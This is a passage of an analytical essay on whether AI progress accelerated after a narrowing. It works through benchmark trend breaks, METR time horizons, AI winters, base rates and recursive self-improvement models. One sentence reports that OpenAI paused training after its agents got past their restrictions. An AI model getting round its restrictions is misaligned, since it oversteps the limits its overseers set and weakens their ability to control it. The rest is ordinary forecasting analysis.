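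| Open-weight model | Released | Score | First closed model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 118.2 | GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 21 months |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 125.5 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 127.7 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.3 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |

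The lag shrank sharply in 2024, to roughly one to three months, though the estimate is imprecise because each score is uncertain by several points. It then seems to have grown again. By the end of 2025, eight months after o3's release, no open-weight model in the table had beaten Qwen's July score. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was also about eight months behind the closed models when measured by the length of the software tasks it could complete.

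The number of AI developers near the frontier rose slightly, so none of this looks like the shakeout in tyres. Company research also became less concentrated in one respect. Klinger and colleagues found that the 15 most active companies took part in almost 60% of AI papers in the mid-2000s, when there were few papers, and in about 25% between 2015 and 2019.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Training a large model takes an enormous number of calculations, so a shortage of computing power could hold back progress. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 11,000 times as much computation to train in 2023 as the largest version of GPT-2 did in 2019, which is about 16-fold growth per year. It estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 24 times as much as GPT-4, or roughly fourfold growth per year. GPT-2 was a small project for its time, which exaggerates the earlier rate. Even so, the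 computation used to train the largest models doesn't seem to have grown faster after 2023.

AI chips were scarce in 2023. In early 2024, UBS analysts estimated that the wait for Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, had fallen from between eight and eleven months to three or four. This is the kind of evidence we would expect from a bottleneck that tightened and then eased, and the drop came shortly before the date Epoch AI gives for faster progress. But a new model takes months to train and test, so chips delivered in February could hardly have led to better models by April.

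Electricity became scarcer later. PJM, which runs the largest American power grid, holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available in a future year. The price for a megawatt of capacity was about $29 a day for the year beginning in June 2024, $270 for the next year and $329 for the year after that. Data centres were a major reason for the increase, though power-station closures and changes to the auction rules also contributed. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total.

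Memory chip prices then began to climb steeply in the autumn of 2025, as manufacturers shifted production towards the fast memory that AI chips need. These price rises are good evidence of tightening bottlenecks, but they came after AI progress and investment had sped up. Growth probably caused much of the scarcity, as with the spinners of Lancashire.

So far the scarcity doesn't seem to have stopped progress. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, examined development at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence that a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

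### The AI winters

Slumps in AI funding are known as AI winters, and the first developed over several years. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding for it then ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review for the British Science Research Council, which then cut its support for AI at most universities. By 1974 the American defence research agency DARPA was also cutting back.

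Funding recovered from about 1980, when companies began to buy expert systems, and grew further when Japan, the United States and Britain started large national programmes. The second winter began in 1987, when the market collapsed for Lisp machines, the specialised computers that ran many expert systems. DARPA again cut its AI spending, attendance at the main American AI conference fell, and funding remained scarce until about 1993.

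Growth followed both AI winters, but after very different intervals. Expert systems took off about six years after the funding cuts of 1974, while the deep-learning boom started in 2012, nearly twenty years after the second winter ended. If both intervals fit a pattern of narrowing before growth, almost any later boom would fit it too.

There is also little sign that the winters caused the later growth. Klinger and colleagues point out that researchers had introduced many of the main ideas behind deep learning in the 1950s and 1980s. Those researchers lacked enough computing power and data. Makers of graphics chips later supplied much of the computing power by improving their products for video games, which they would have done whether or not AI had a winter.

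The second AI winter did not shift resources towards neural networks, the approach that later succeeded, because money for them was also scarce in those years. This weakens the argument that the winter helped by discrediting expert systems and so freeing people to try something else.

Progress continued when funding fell. Chess programs kept improving through the second AI winter, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The winters were slumps in funding and confidence, and showing that AI systems' abilities also slumped would require measuring those abilities separately.

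The pauses of 2026 were voluntary, whereas in the historical cases people could not go faster or could not afford to. OpenAI paused some of its training more than once after its agents got past their restrictions, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes. Because these companies could have continued, fast progress after such a pause might show only that they had resumed work.

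### The break of 2024

To find out when progress sped up, Epoch AI selected the 17 models that had set a new record on its index, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two joined straight lines to their scores and found that the best fit had the lines meeting on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as an acceleration of about 90%.

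The date is quite imprecise. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation on random resamples of the models, 90% of the dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024. The later pace was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. Two lines fitted better than one in most resamples, but Epoch AI did not compare them with a smooth curve, though it acknowledges in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that real accelerations might be gradual.

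The index also has no natural unit, unlike tyre output, so a model that scores 150 is not a fifth better than one that scores 125. The distance between scores depends on how Epoch AI's statistical model converts test results into points. The break means that the line became steeper on this particular scale.

A broader analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of AI progress and compared how well they predicted later results. On three of the measures, the most accurate predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

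The fourth measure, based on unusual programming problems that models must solve in five attempts without other tools, showed no acceleration. The other three depend mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can use such checks to train models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

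The dates make it harder to argue that reasoning models caused the break. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's best estimate of when the break occurred. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same objection using a different measure, on which the faster trend began around February or March 2024 and included several models without built-in reasoning.

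Epoch AI's method may have placed the break too early. Its two lines have to meet, so they cannot represent a sudden jump. Suppose the pace changed with o1-preview, and that this model also brought a one-off gain of 3 points. If we extend the steeper line backwards, it crosses the older one earlier by

3 / (15.5 − 8.3) = 0.42 years

or about five months, which brings us back to April. A jump of this size is plausible, since o1-preview scored 2.9 points more than the previous best model and o1 scored another 7 points in December.

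However, the best score had already risen by 5 points between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in late May, and neither was a reasoning model. The scores are uncertain enough that part of this rise could be noise. There is fairly good evidence that progress sped up at some point in 2024, but not enough to tell whether this happened in the spring or the autumn.

### The length of tasks

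METR's main measure of progress is the time horizon, the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the model's success rate. A time horizon of two hours therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

METR found in a 2025 paper that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days since 2019. With newer models added, the figure was 196 days by January 2026, when METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date and the set of tasks.

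| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the figures for the new tasks since 2019 still use the old estimates for those models.

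The time horizon is measured in minutes, so here a shorter doubling time means a higher growth rate. The three windows overlap, and the longest includes the fast years after 2023. Starting later excludes more of the slow years but leaves fewer models, so each one has more influence on the trend. For models since 2023, METR gives a 95% range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time on the new tasks. The range for the whole period on the old tasks is 162 to 223 days, so the faster growth is probably more than noise.

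The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimate for the first version of GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raising the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes. The two models were released 877 days apart, so their estimates imply a doubling time of about 188 days on the old tasks and 148 days on the new ones. METR considers the new set better but suspects that its mix of difficulties is slightly different from the old one's.

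In March 2026 METR corrected its curve-fitting formula, which had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat and raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent values by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A 20% fall removes about a third of a doubling, out of nearly eight since 2024 at 89 days each, so the doubling time would lengthen by only a few days.

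Other choices matter more for individual models. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but leaving out publicly available tasks reduces this to about 7. Counting all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes also lowers the estimate, to 9 hours, even though this improves its record. The fitted curve can then drop more steeply, so it reaches 50% sooner.

The measurement is weakest for long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more have a measured human time, and METR estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models' time horizons fell in 2025. In a note for METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work wrote that many people overstate its precision.

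By 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what these tasks could measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The series can therefore support the claim that progress sped up around 2024, but it is of little use for dating a later speed-up.

### A further acceleration at Anthropic

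METR's examination of Anthropic produced evidence that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This comparison uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that estimates of the effect range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

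The case for acceleration depends heavily on models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make the acceleration clearer, but they are also the last points in the series, where estimates of a change in trend are least reliable.

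In its main comparison, METR treats March 2024 to October 2025 as the slow period, but Epoch AI dates the acceleration to before most of those months. Both can be right if progress sped up twice. But METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, in which case part of the later acceleration would be a return to normal.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain why AI progress sped up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If so, progress sped up because AI became a new and rapidly improving input to research, without a narrowing phase.

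### Which came first

The table below puts the changes on one timeline.

| Date | Narrowing, widening or relief | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|
| About 1974–80 and 1987–93 | Funding for AI falls | |
| 2012 onwards | Research topics become more diverse | AI papers multiply |
| 2017 | Topic diversity stops rising | |
| After 2022 | Language models displace other topics | |
| Early 2024 | Waits for AI chips become shorter | |
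| April 2024 (range March 2023 to August 2024) | | Epoch AI's index rises faster |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | |
| October 2025 | | Anthropic's models improve faster |

Research converging on language models is the best candidate for a narrowing that came before faster progress. Counted from 2017, the convergence preceded the April 2024 break in the trend by about seven years; counted from the end of 2022, it did so by little more than a year. Nobody chose between these starting dates before knowing when progress sped up. If the true break came in early 2023, at the start of Epoch AI's range, a convergence dated to the end of 2022 hardly preceded it.

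There is no good comparison group either. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike for years, so an acceleration at almost any date would have followed a fall in diversity. Epoch AI's capability data begin in December 2021, too late to show what happened to progress when topic diversity stopped rising in 2017.

Most developers now build on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Settling on one design may have sped up progress by letting companies risk billions on data centres suited to it, as the dominant-design theory predicts. Estimates that training computation grew enormously between GPT-2 and GPT-4 fit the idea that companies spent more on it. But computation seems to have been growing more slowly at the time of the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to 2024, so more spending on larger training runs cannot easily explain that acceleration.

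Reasoning models are harder to classify. In one sense they are a product of convergence. Developers build them from ordinary language models, usually transformers, and within about seven months of o1-preview, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic and xAI had all released their own. They could not have copied the idea so fast if the field had been split among many incompatible designs.

In another sense, reasoning models are a new line of work. Developers had mainly improved language models by making them larger and training them on more text. With reasoning models, they put much more effort into reinforcement learning and let the model do more computation for each answer. The overall design had settled, as it had for airliners when jet engines arrived, but a major part was still open to experiment, and the gain came from changes to that part.

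By 2024, reinforcement learning had been a separate branch of AI research for decades. DeepMind had combined it with an older search technique in AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Klinger and colleagues used AlphaGo as an example of why diversity is valuable, since researchers can combine only the approaches that somebody has kept working on. Reasoning models fit that argument at least as well as they fit the claim that narrowing leads to growth.

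How long the faster trend lasts may depend on this new method. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. METR's findings at Anthropic so far suggest the opposite. Models also seem to have improved at answering without writing out their reasoning. On one set of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly all of the tasks, but it suggests that longer written reasoning accounts for only part of the recent progress.

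## The argument from historical precedent to AI

Even if AI research did converge before progress sped up, a forecaster who wants to predict further growth from that needs an argument linking AI to tyres, spinning wheels and plagues. Nobody seems to have written it out in full, but it would need three premises:

1. When a technology or an economy has narrowed, its growth is more likely to speed up later.
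2. AI has narrowed in the same sense as the historical cases.
3. The mechanism that linked narrowing to faster growth in those cases also operates in AI.

The conclusion is that we should expect AI to expand rapidly. If the three premises are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 34%. This differs from the chance of rapid expansion, which could also happen for reasons unrelated to narrowing.

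### The failures that go missing

Most of the evidence that narrowing leads to growth comes from histories of things that grew. Even systematic studies lose some of the failures. Agarwal started from the 46 products that Gort and Klepper had studied, but could not use 15 of them. She left out DDT and cryogenic tanks because manufacturers discontinued them between 1973 and 1991, the years she was adding to the data. An industry that shrinks to nothing is a clear case of narrowing without later growth, and it is the kind most likely to be missing from the data. She also left out some successes, such as nylon and computers, because of gaps in the trade listings or changes of definition, and few products have ever grown as fast as computers.

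Suppose that 100 industries narrow and 40 of them later speed up. Of the 60 that don't, 45 disappear from the directories. A researcher who works from the directories will find 55 industries, 40 of which sped up, and will report a success rate of 73% when the true rate is 40%.

Even a complete record of the industries that narrowed would need a comparison group. If 100 of 1,000 technologies will speed up sharply in the next twenty years, a forecaster with no other information should give each one a 10% chance. Suppose that 80 of those 100 narrowed first. The table shows how much narrowing should change the forecast under two assumptions about how many of the other 900 also narrowed.

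| Share of the other 900 that narrowed | Technologies that narrowed | Of these, speed up | Chance after narrowing | Chance without narrowing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 620 | 80 | 13% | 5% |
| 20% | 260 | 80 | 31% | 3% |

This is Bayes's rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × (share of accelerations that followed narrowing / share of other cases that narrowed)

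The odds of acceleration start at 1 to 9. If 80% of the technologies that accelerated narrowed first, and 60% of the others also narrowed, we multiply the odds by 80/60, which gives 1.33 to 9, or a probability of 13%. If only 20% of the others narrowed, we multiply by four and get 31%. Narrowing would make acceleration more likely than not only if fewer than 9% of the others had narrowed.

Narrowing in the number of firms is far too common to be strong evidence that growth will accelerate. The number of firms reached a distinct peak in 26 of Agarwal's 33 products, or 79%. If 79% of all technologies narrow and 10% speed up, only about 13% of those that narrow would speed up, even if every acceleration followed a narrowing. A rarer event, such as a plague that kills a third of the population, could be much better evidence, but a forecaster would have to show that growth usually followed it.

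### Sorting the cases

The next table sorts some of the historical cases by whether something narrowed and whether growth sped up within the following twenty years.

| Case | What narrowed | Faster growth within twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| American tyres, 1920s | Number of firms | No, the growth rate roughly halved |
| Antibiotics | Number of firms | No |
| American nuclear reactors, 1960s | Designs and firms | Orders rose for a few years, then stopped |
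| Aircraft, 1933–42 | Designs | Apparently, but the war may explain it |
| English cotton, 1750s and 1760s | Supply of spinners | Yes, and it lasted |
| Body armour, 16th and 17th centuries | Protection a soldier could carry | No |
| Electronics, 1950s | Capacity to solder parts by hand | No, progress in computing stayed smooth |
| American factories before 1919 | Productivity growth (a plateau) | Yes, during the 1920s |
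| England after the Black Death | Population | No, productivity grew only 250 years later |
| Egypt after the Black Death | Population | No |
| Ball-point pens and video recorders | Nothing | No, growth slowed sharply |
| Light sources before the laser of 1960 | Nothing in the preceding decades | Yes |
| Telecommunications before fibre optics | Nothing obvious | Yes, though perhaps as part of a longer trend |

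Of the ten cases with narrowing, cotton and American factories clearly sped up, and aircraft may have. Two of the four technologies without narrowing also sped up (counting pens and video recorders as separate technologies). These proportions mean very little, because writers chose most of the cases to illustrate or attack some theory. But the cases do show that speedups sometimes occur and sometimes don't, both with and without narrowing.

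Small changes to the rules also change which cases count as successes. England after the Black Death counts as a success if the window is 300 years. The tyre industry does too if we count the number of tyres added each year instead of the growth rate.

For a fair test, researchers would set such rules before collecting the data. They could start with every new product listed in an old edition of the *Thomas Register*, the directory of American manufacturers that Agarwal used, including products that later vanished. They might count a product as narrowed if its number of producers fell 40% below its peak within ten years. They might count it as accelerating if its output growth rate then rose by at least two percentage points for eight years, starting within twenty years of the narrowing. Discontinued products would count as not accelerating.

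Each product that narrowed would need to be compared with one that had not, of about the same age and in the same years. Whoever dates the narrowing should not see the output figures, and whoever dates the accelerations should not see the numbers of firms.

The test would also need to be large. If narrowing raised the chance of acceleration from 5% to 13%, researchers would need about 220 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it raised the chance from 3% to 31%, about 25 in each group would be enough. Agarwal found output figures for only 17 products in all, so she could have missed even the larger effect.

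### Which precedents to use

AI has hardly narrowed by some measures. Research converged on language models, but the number of developers close to the best score rose slightly. Whether AI has narrowed "in the same sense" as the precedents therefore depends on which precedents we choose. The forecast for AI also varies greatly with this choice, because forecasters take their base rate from a chosen set of past cases, called a reference class.

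| Reference class | Past cases | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured products | Dozens | Growth slows as the product ages |
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computers and a few others | Productivity growth rises after a delay of decades |
| Growth modes | Two changes, to farming and to industry | World output doubles in weeks or months |

The forecast for the next growth mode is based on Hanson's doubling times for earlier ones. By his estimates, growth became about 246 times as fast with the change from hunting to farming, and about 144 times as fast again with the change from farming to industry. Another speedup in that range would make the world economy double every nine to sixteen days. If industry's doubling time is instead the more familiar 15 years, the second speedup was only about 61-fold, and the forecast doubling time becomes three weeks to three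 months. In a 2008 essay, *Economics of the Singularity*, Hanson suggested that machines able to do most human work could bring about such a speedup.

If the world economy normally grows by 3% a year, adding steam's largest contribution to British growth, 0.4 percentage points, would raise that to 3.4%. A doubling time of three months would multiply output by sixteen in a year. Suppose a forecaster thinks the precedents of products and general-purpose technologies imply almost no chance of such growth, but growth modes imply a 30% chance. Giving growth modes a tenth of the weight produces an overall probability of 3%, while giving them half produces 15%. The estimate depends mostly on these weights, and the two past changes in growth mode provide little evidence for choosing them.

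An argument that takes its narrowing from manufactured products and its acceleration from growth modes has no reference class in which the two go together. Narrowing is most common among manufactured products, but their growth usually slows afterwards. Hanson's model of growth modes includes dramatic accelerations but no shakeout, shortage or slump before them.

The classes of precedent also lead to forecasts of different quantities. Agarwal measured the output of a product, economists who study steam measure its effect on productivity, and Hanson measures world output. Growth in sales of AI services could slow, as it does for other maturing products, while AI speeds up growth in the rest of the economy.

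Korzekwa compared AI with a different class, advances that brought important new capabilities. He left out instruments useful only for research, as well as many record-breaking ships and buildings, because people often made those bigger simply by deciding to. This choice is reasonable, but he thought new evidence would most likely lead him to narrow the class further. If every counterexample is excluded from the class, no evidence can count against the pattern.

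Critics of historical analogies argue more broadly that anyone free to choose the metric and period can find a precedent for any forecast. For example, nuclear weapons were a jump equal to thousands of years of earlier progress in energy released per kilogram, but the research group AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost of that energy. Forecasters can therefore cite nuclear weapons as a precedent for either sudden or gradual change in AI, depending on which metric they choose.

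But anyone who rejects all precedents still has to assign some probability to rapid growth, and without a base rate it is hard to say whether 1% or 50% is the more sensible starting point. They could instead reason from a model of how AI develops, but the accuracy of past models is itself a reference class for how far to trust a new one. It is more practical to choose the metric and reference class before seeing which forecast they give, and to publish the forecasts from other reasonable choices as well.

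Knowledge of the mechanism is sometimes a better guide than any analogy. By the 1920s, physicists knew from measurements of atomic masses that atomic nuclei held millions of times more energy per kilogram than any explosive. Nobody could have inferred that from the slow improvement of explosives over the previous century. For AI, the closest equivalent would be an estimate of how much an improvement in AI speeds up the next round of AI research.

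### Feedback from automated research

Shakeouts, shortages and slumps play little part in most predictions of explosive growth from AI. The usual argument is that AI systems will do AI research and produce better systems, which will do better research, a process often called recursive self-improvement. Hyperdimensional's February 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that, beginning within a year or two, automation will expand the effective workforce of each leading AI company from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands.

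Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) presents an influential model of this process. It tracks effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As AI takes over more tasks, investors pay for more chips and AI helps improve both chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

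Suppose doing every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing a fifth of them. If computation grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold and closes the gap in 3.7 years. If AI makes algorithms improve three times as fast, efficiency grows 27-fold a year and the gap closes in about two years. The time depends heavily on the size of the gap, which nobody has measured.

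In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated that if AI fully automated the software side of AI research, there would be a roughly 60% chance of more than three years' worth of progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

A feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration, because each discovery may make the next one harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop has to be. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that keeps rising as the technology improves, even with no increase in staff or computing power. It occurs when three quantities multiply to more than 1:

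return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have been roughly tripling every year, so Cunningham and colleagues put the return at 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 (one natural-log unit) adds about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

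In practice, one point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual productivity gain has been about 9% a point, on a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped programmers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% a point. Gains of 15% a point would have made them nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough.

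They also think it is getting stronger, which an average over 16 points can hide. If the engineers' productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% a point, well above the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal programming grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. In Anthropic's comparison of research choices made by AI and by human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models.

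The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect differ widely. The next table repeats their calculation for several of these estimates, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per point needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
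| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their main assumption) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9% a point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But if companies now use so much AI in their research that total effort is growing much faster than threefold, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The finding that AI falls short of self-sustaining acceleration is therefore tentative. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's authors, called the calibration "very loose" in a July 2026 note and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

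Computing power may limit the loop even if AI can supply any number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and other work rather than final training runs. A hundred thousand automated researchers with no additional chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments, unless they found ways to learn more from each one. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers can replace extra experiments have so far been inconclusive.

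### Weak links

Faster progress in AI research would not necessarily make the economy grow faster. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a chain of tasks in which every task is essential. Even if machines do most tasks very well, output still depends on the tasks that people do slowly. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. When it is below 1, even unlimited amounts of some inputs cannot make up for a shortage of the rest. Jones and Tonetti assume a value of 0.3, which makes tasks harder to substitute than the inputs in the earlier bottleneck example.

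A simplified version of their model shows how strong this assumption is. In this version, workers are spread evenly among equally important tasks, and machines can then do some of those tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. The table shows total output, starting from 1.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|
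| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |
| 100% | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The largest gains from automation come when the last tasks are automated. Even perfect machines for half of all tasks would raise output by only about a third if the displaced workers found nothing else useful to do. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

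Jones and Tonetti have some evidence for weak links. Computer chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. The assumed value of 0.3 also agrees with a review of studies on how well capital replaces labour, though other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7.

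Jones and Tonetti's history of automation is more encouraging for growth. They estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If American businesses had given machines no new tasks after 1950, 87% of their later productivity growth would have disappeared, even with machines improving as they did. These results depend on knowing which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti got this information by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call heroic.

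They then project two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth speeds up for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite incomes are impossible in a real economy, but the result shows that in this model weak links only delay a growth explosion.

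Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary and warn that its numbers may change. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes an earlier version in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable only after 2100. These figures may belong to a different scenario from the one with a date of 2060.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but expects automation to come sooner. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, while the blog post predicts at least 30%. An economy doubles in 5.7 years at 13% and in 2.6 years at 30%, and both rates are far outside modern experience. The two sources disagree mainly about when machines will take over the last tasks, and we cannot predict that from past automation if AI can learn many different tasks at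 once.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, because organisations have to find uses for it, change how they work and learn what is safe. A survey they cite found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

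Adoption has grown since then, but its effects still seemed small in a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories. It is weaker for AI research, because a developer can use a new model internally as soon as it is ready, without waiting for customers or most regulators. Cunningham and colleagues therefore allow that AI may improve rapidly at tasks such as programming and mathematics while the wider economy changes slowly. If that happened, measurements at AI companies and national growth figures could support opposite sides of the debate for years.

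### Which arguments need a prior narrowing

None of the main arguments for rapid growth requires AI to narrow first. Davidson's model would work equally well with five AI developers or fifty. Hanson's argument requires only a new source of growth that expands faster than the old one. Cunningham and colleagues' condition contains no term for the number of designs or firms, and a slump in AI funding would, if anything, weaken the loop by reducing the money for chips.

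Jones and Tonetti's model comes closest to a narrow phase followed by growth, because the tasks that still need people become an ever tighter bottleneck until machines take them over. But growth rises throughout their simulations, and the bottleneck only limits it. A forecaster using this model would have to count the tasks that still need people, but could ignore whether AI researchers were converging on one design.

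The sceptics' argument doesn't depend on a narrowing phase either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, but they do not claim that a longer wait leads to faster growth afterwards.

The arguments that do depend on narrowing support more modest predictions. The productivity J-curve on its own leads only to a temporary catch-up, and the dominant-design theory predicts cheaper production and larger sales rather than self-reinforcing growth.

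Narrowing may even end a burst of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI speeds up only some parts of its own development, such as making existing programs run efficiently, where it can easily check the result. Progress would be fast for a while, then stall, as in the earlier bottleneck example, unless AI also learned to improve the other parts.
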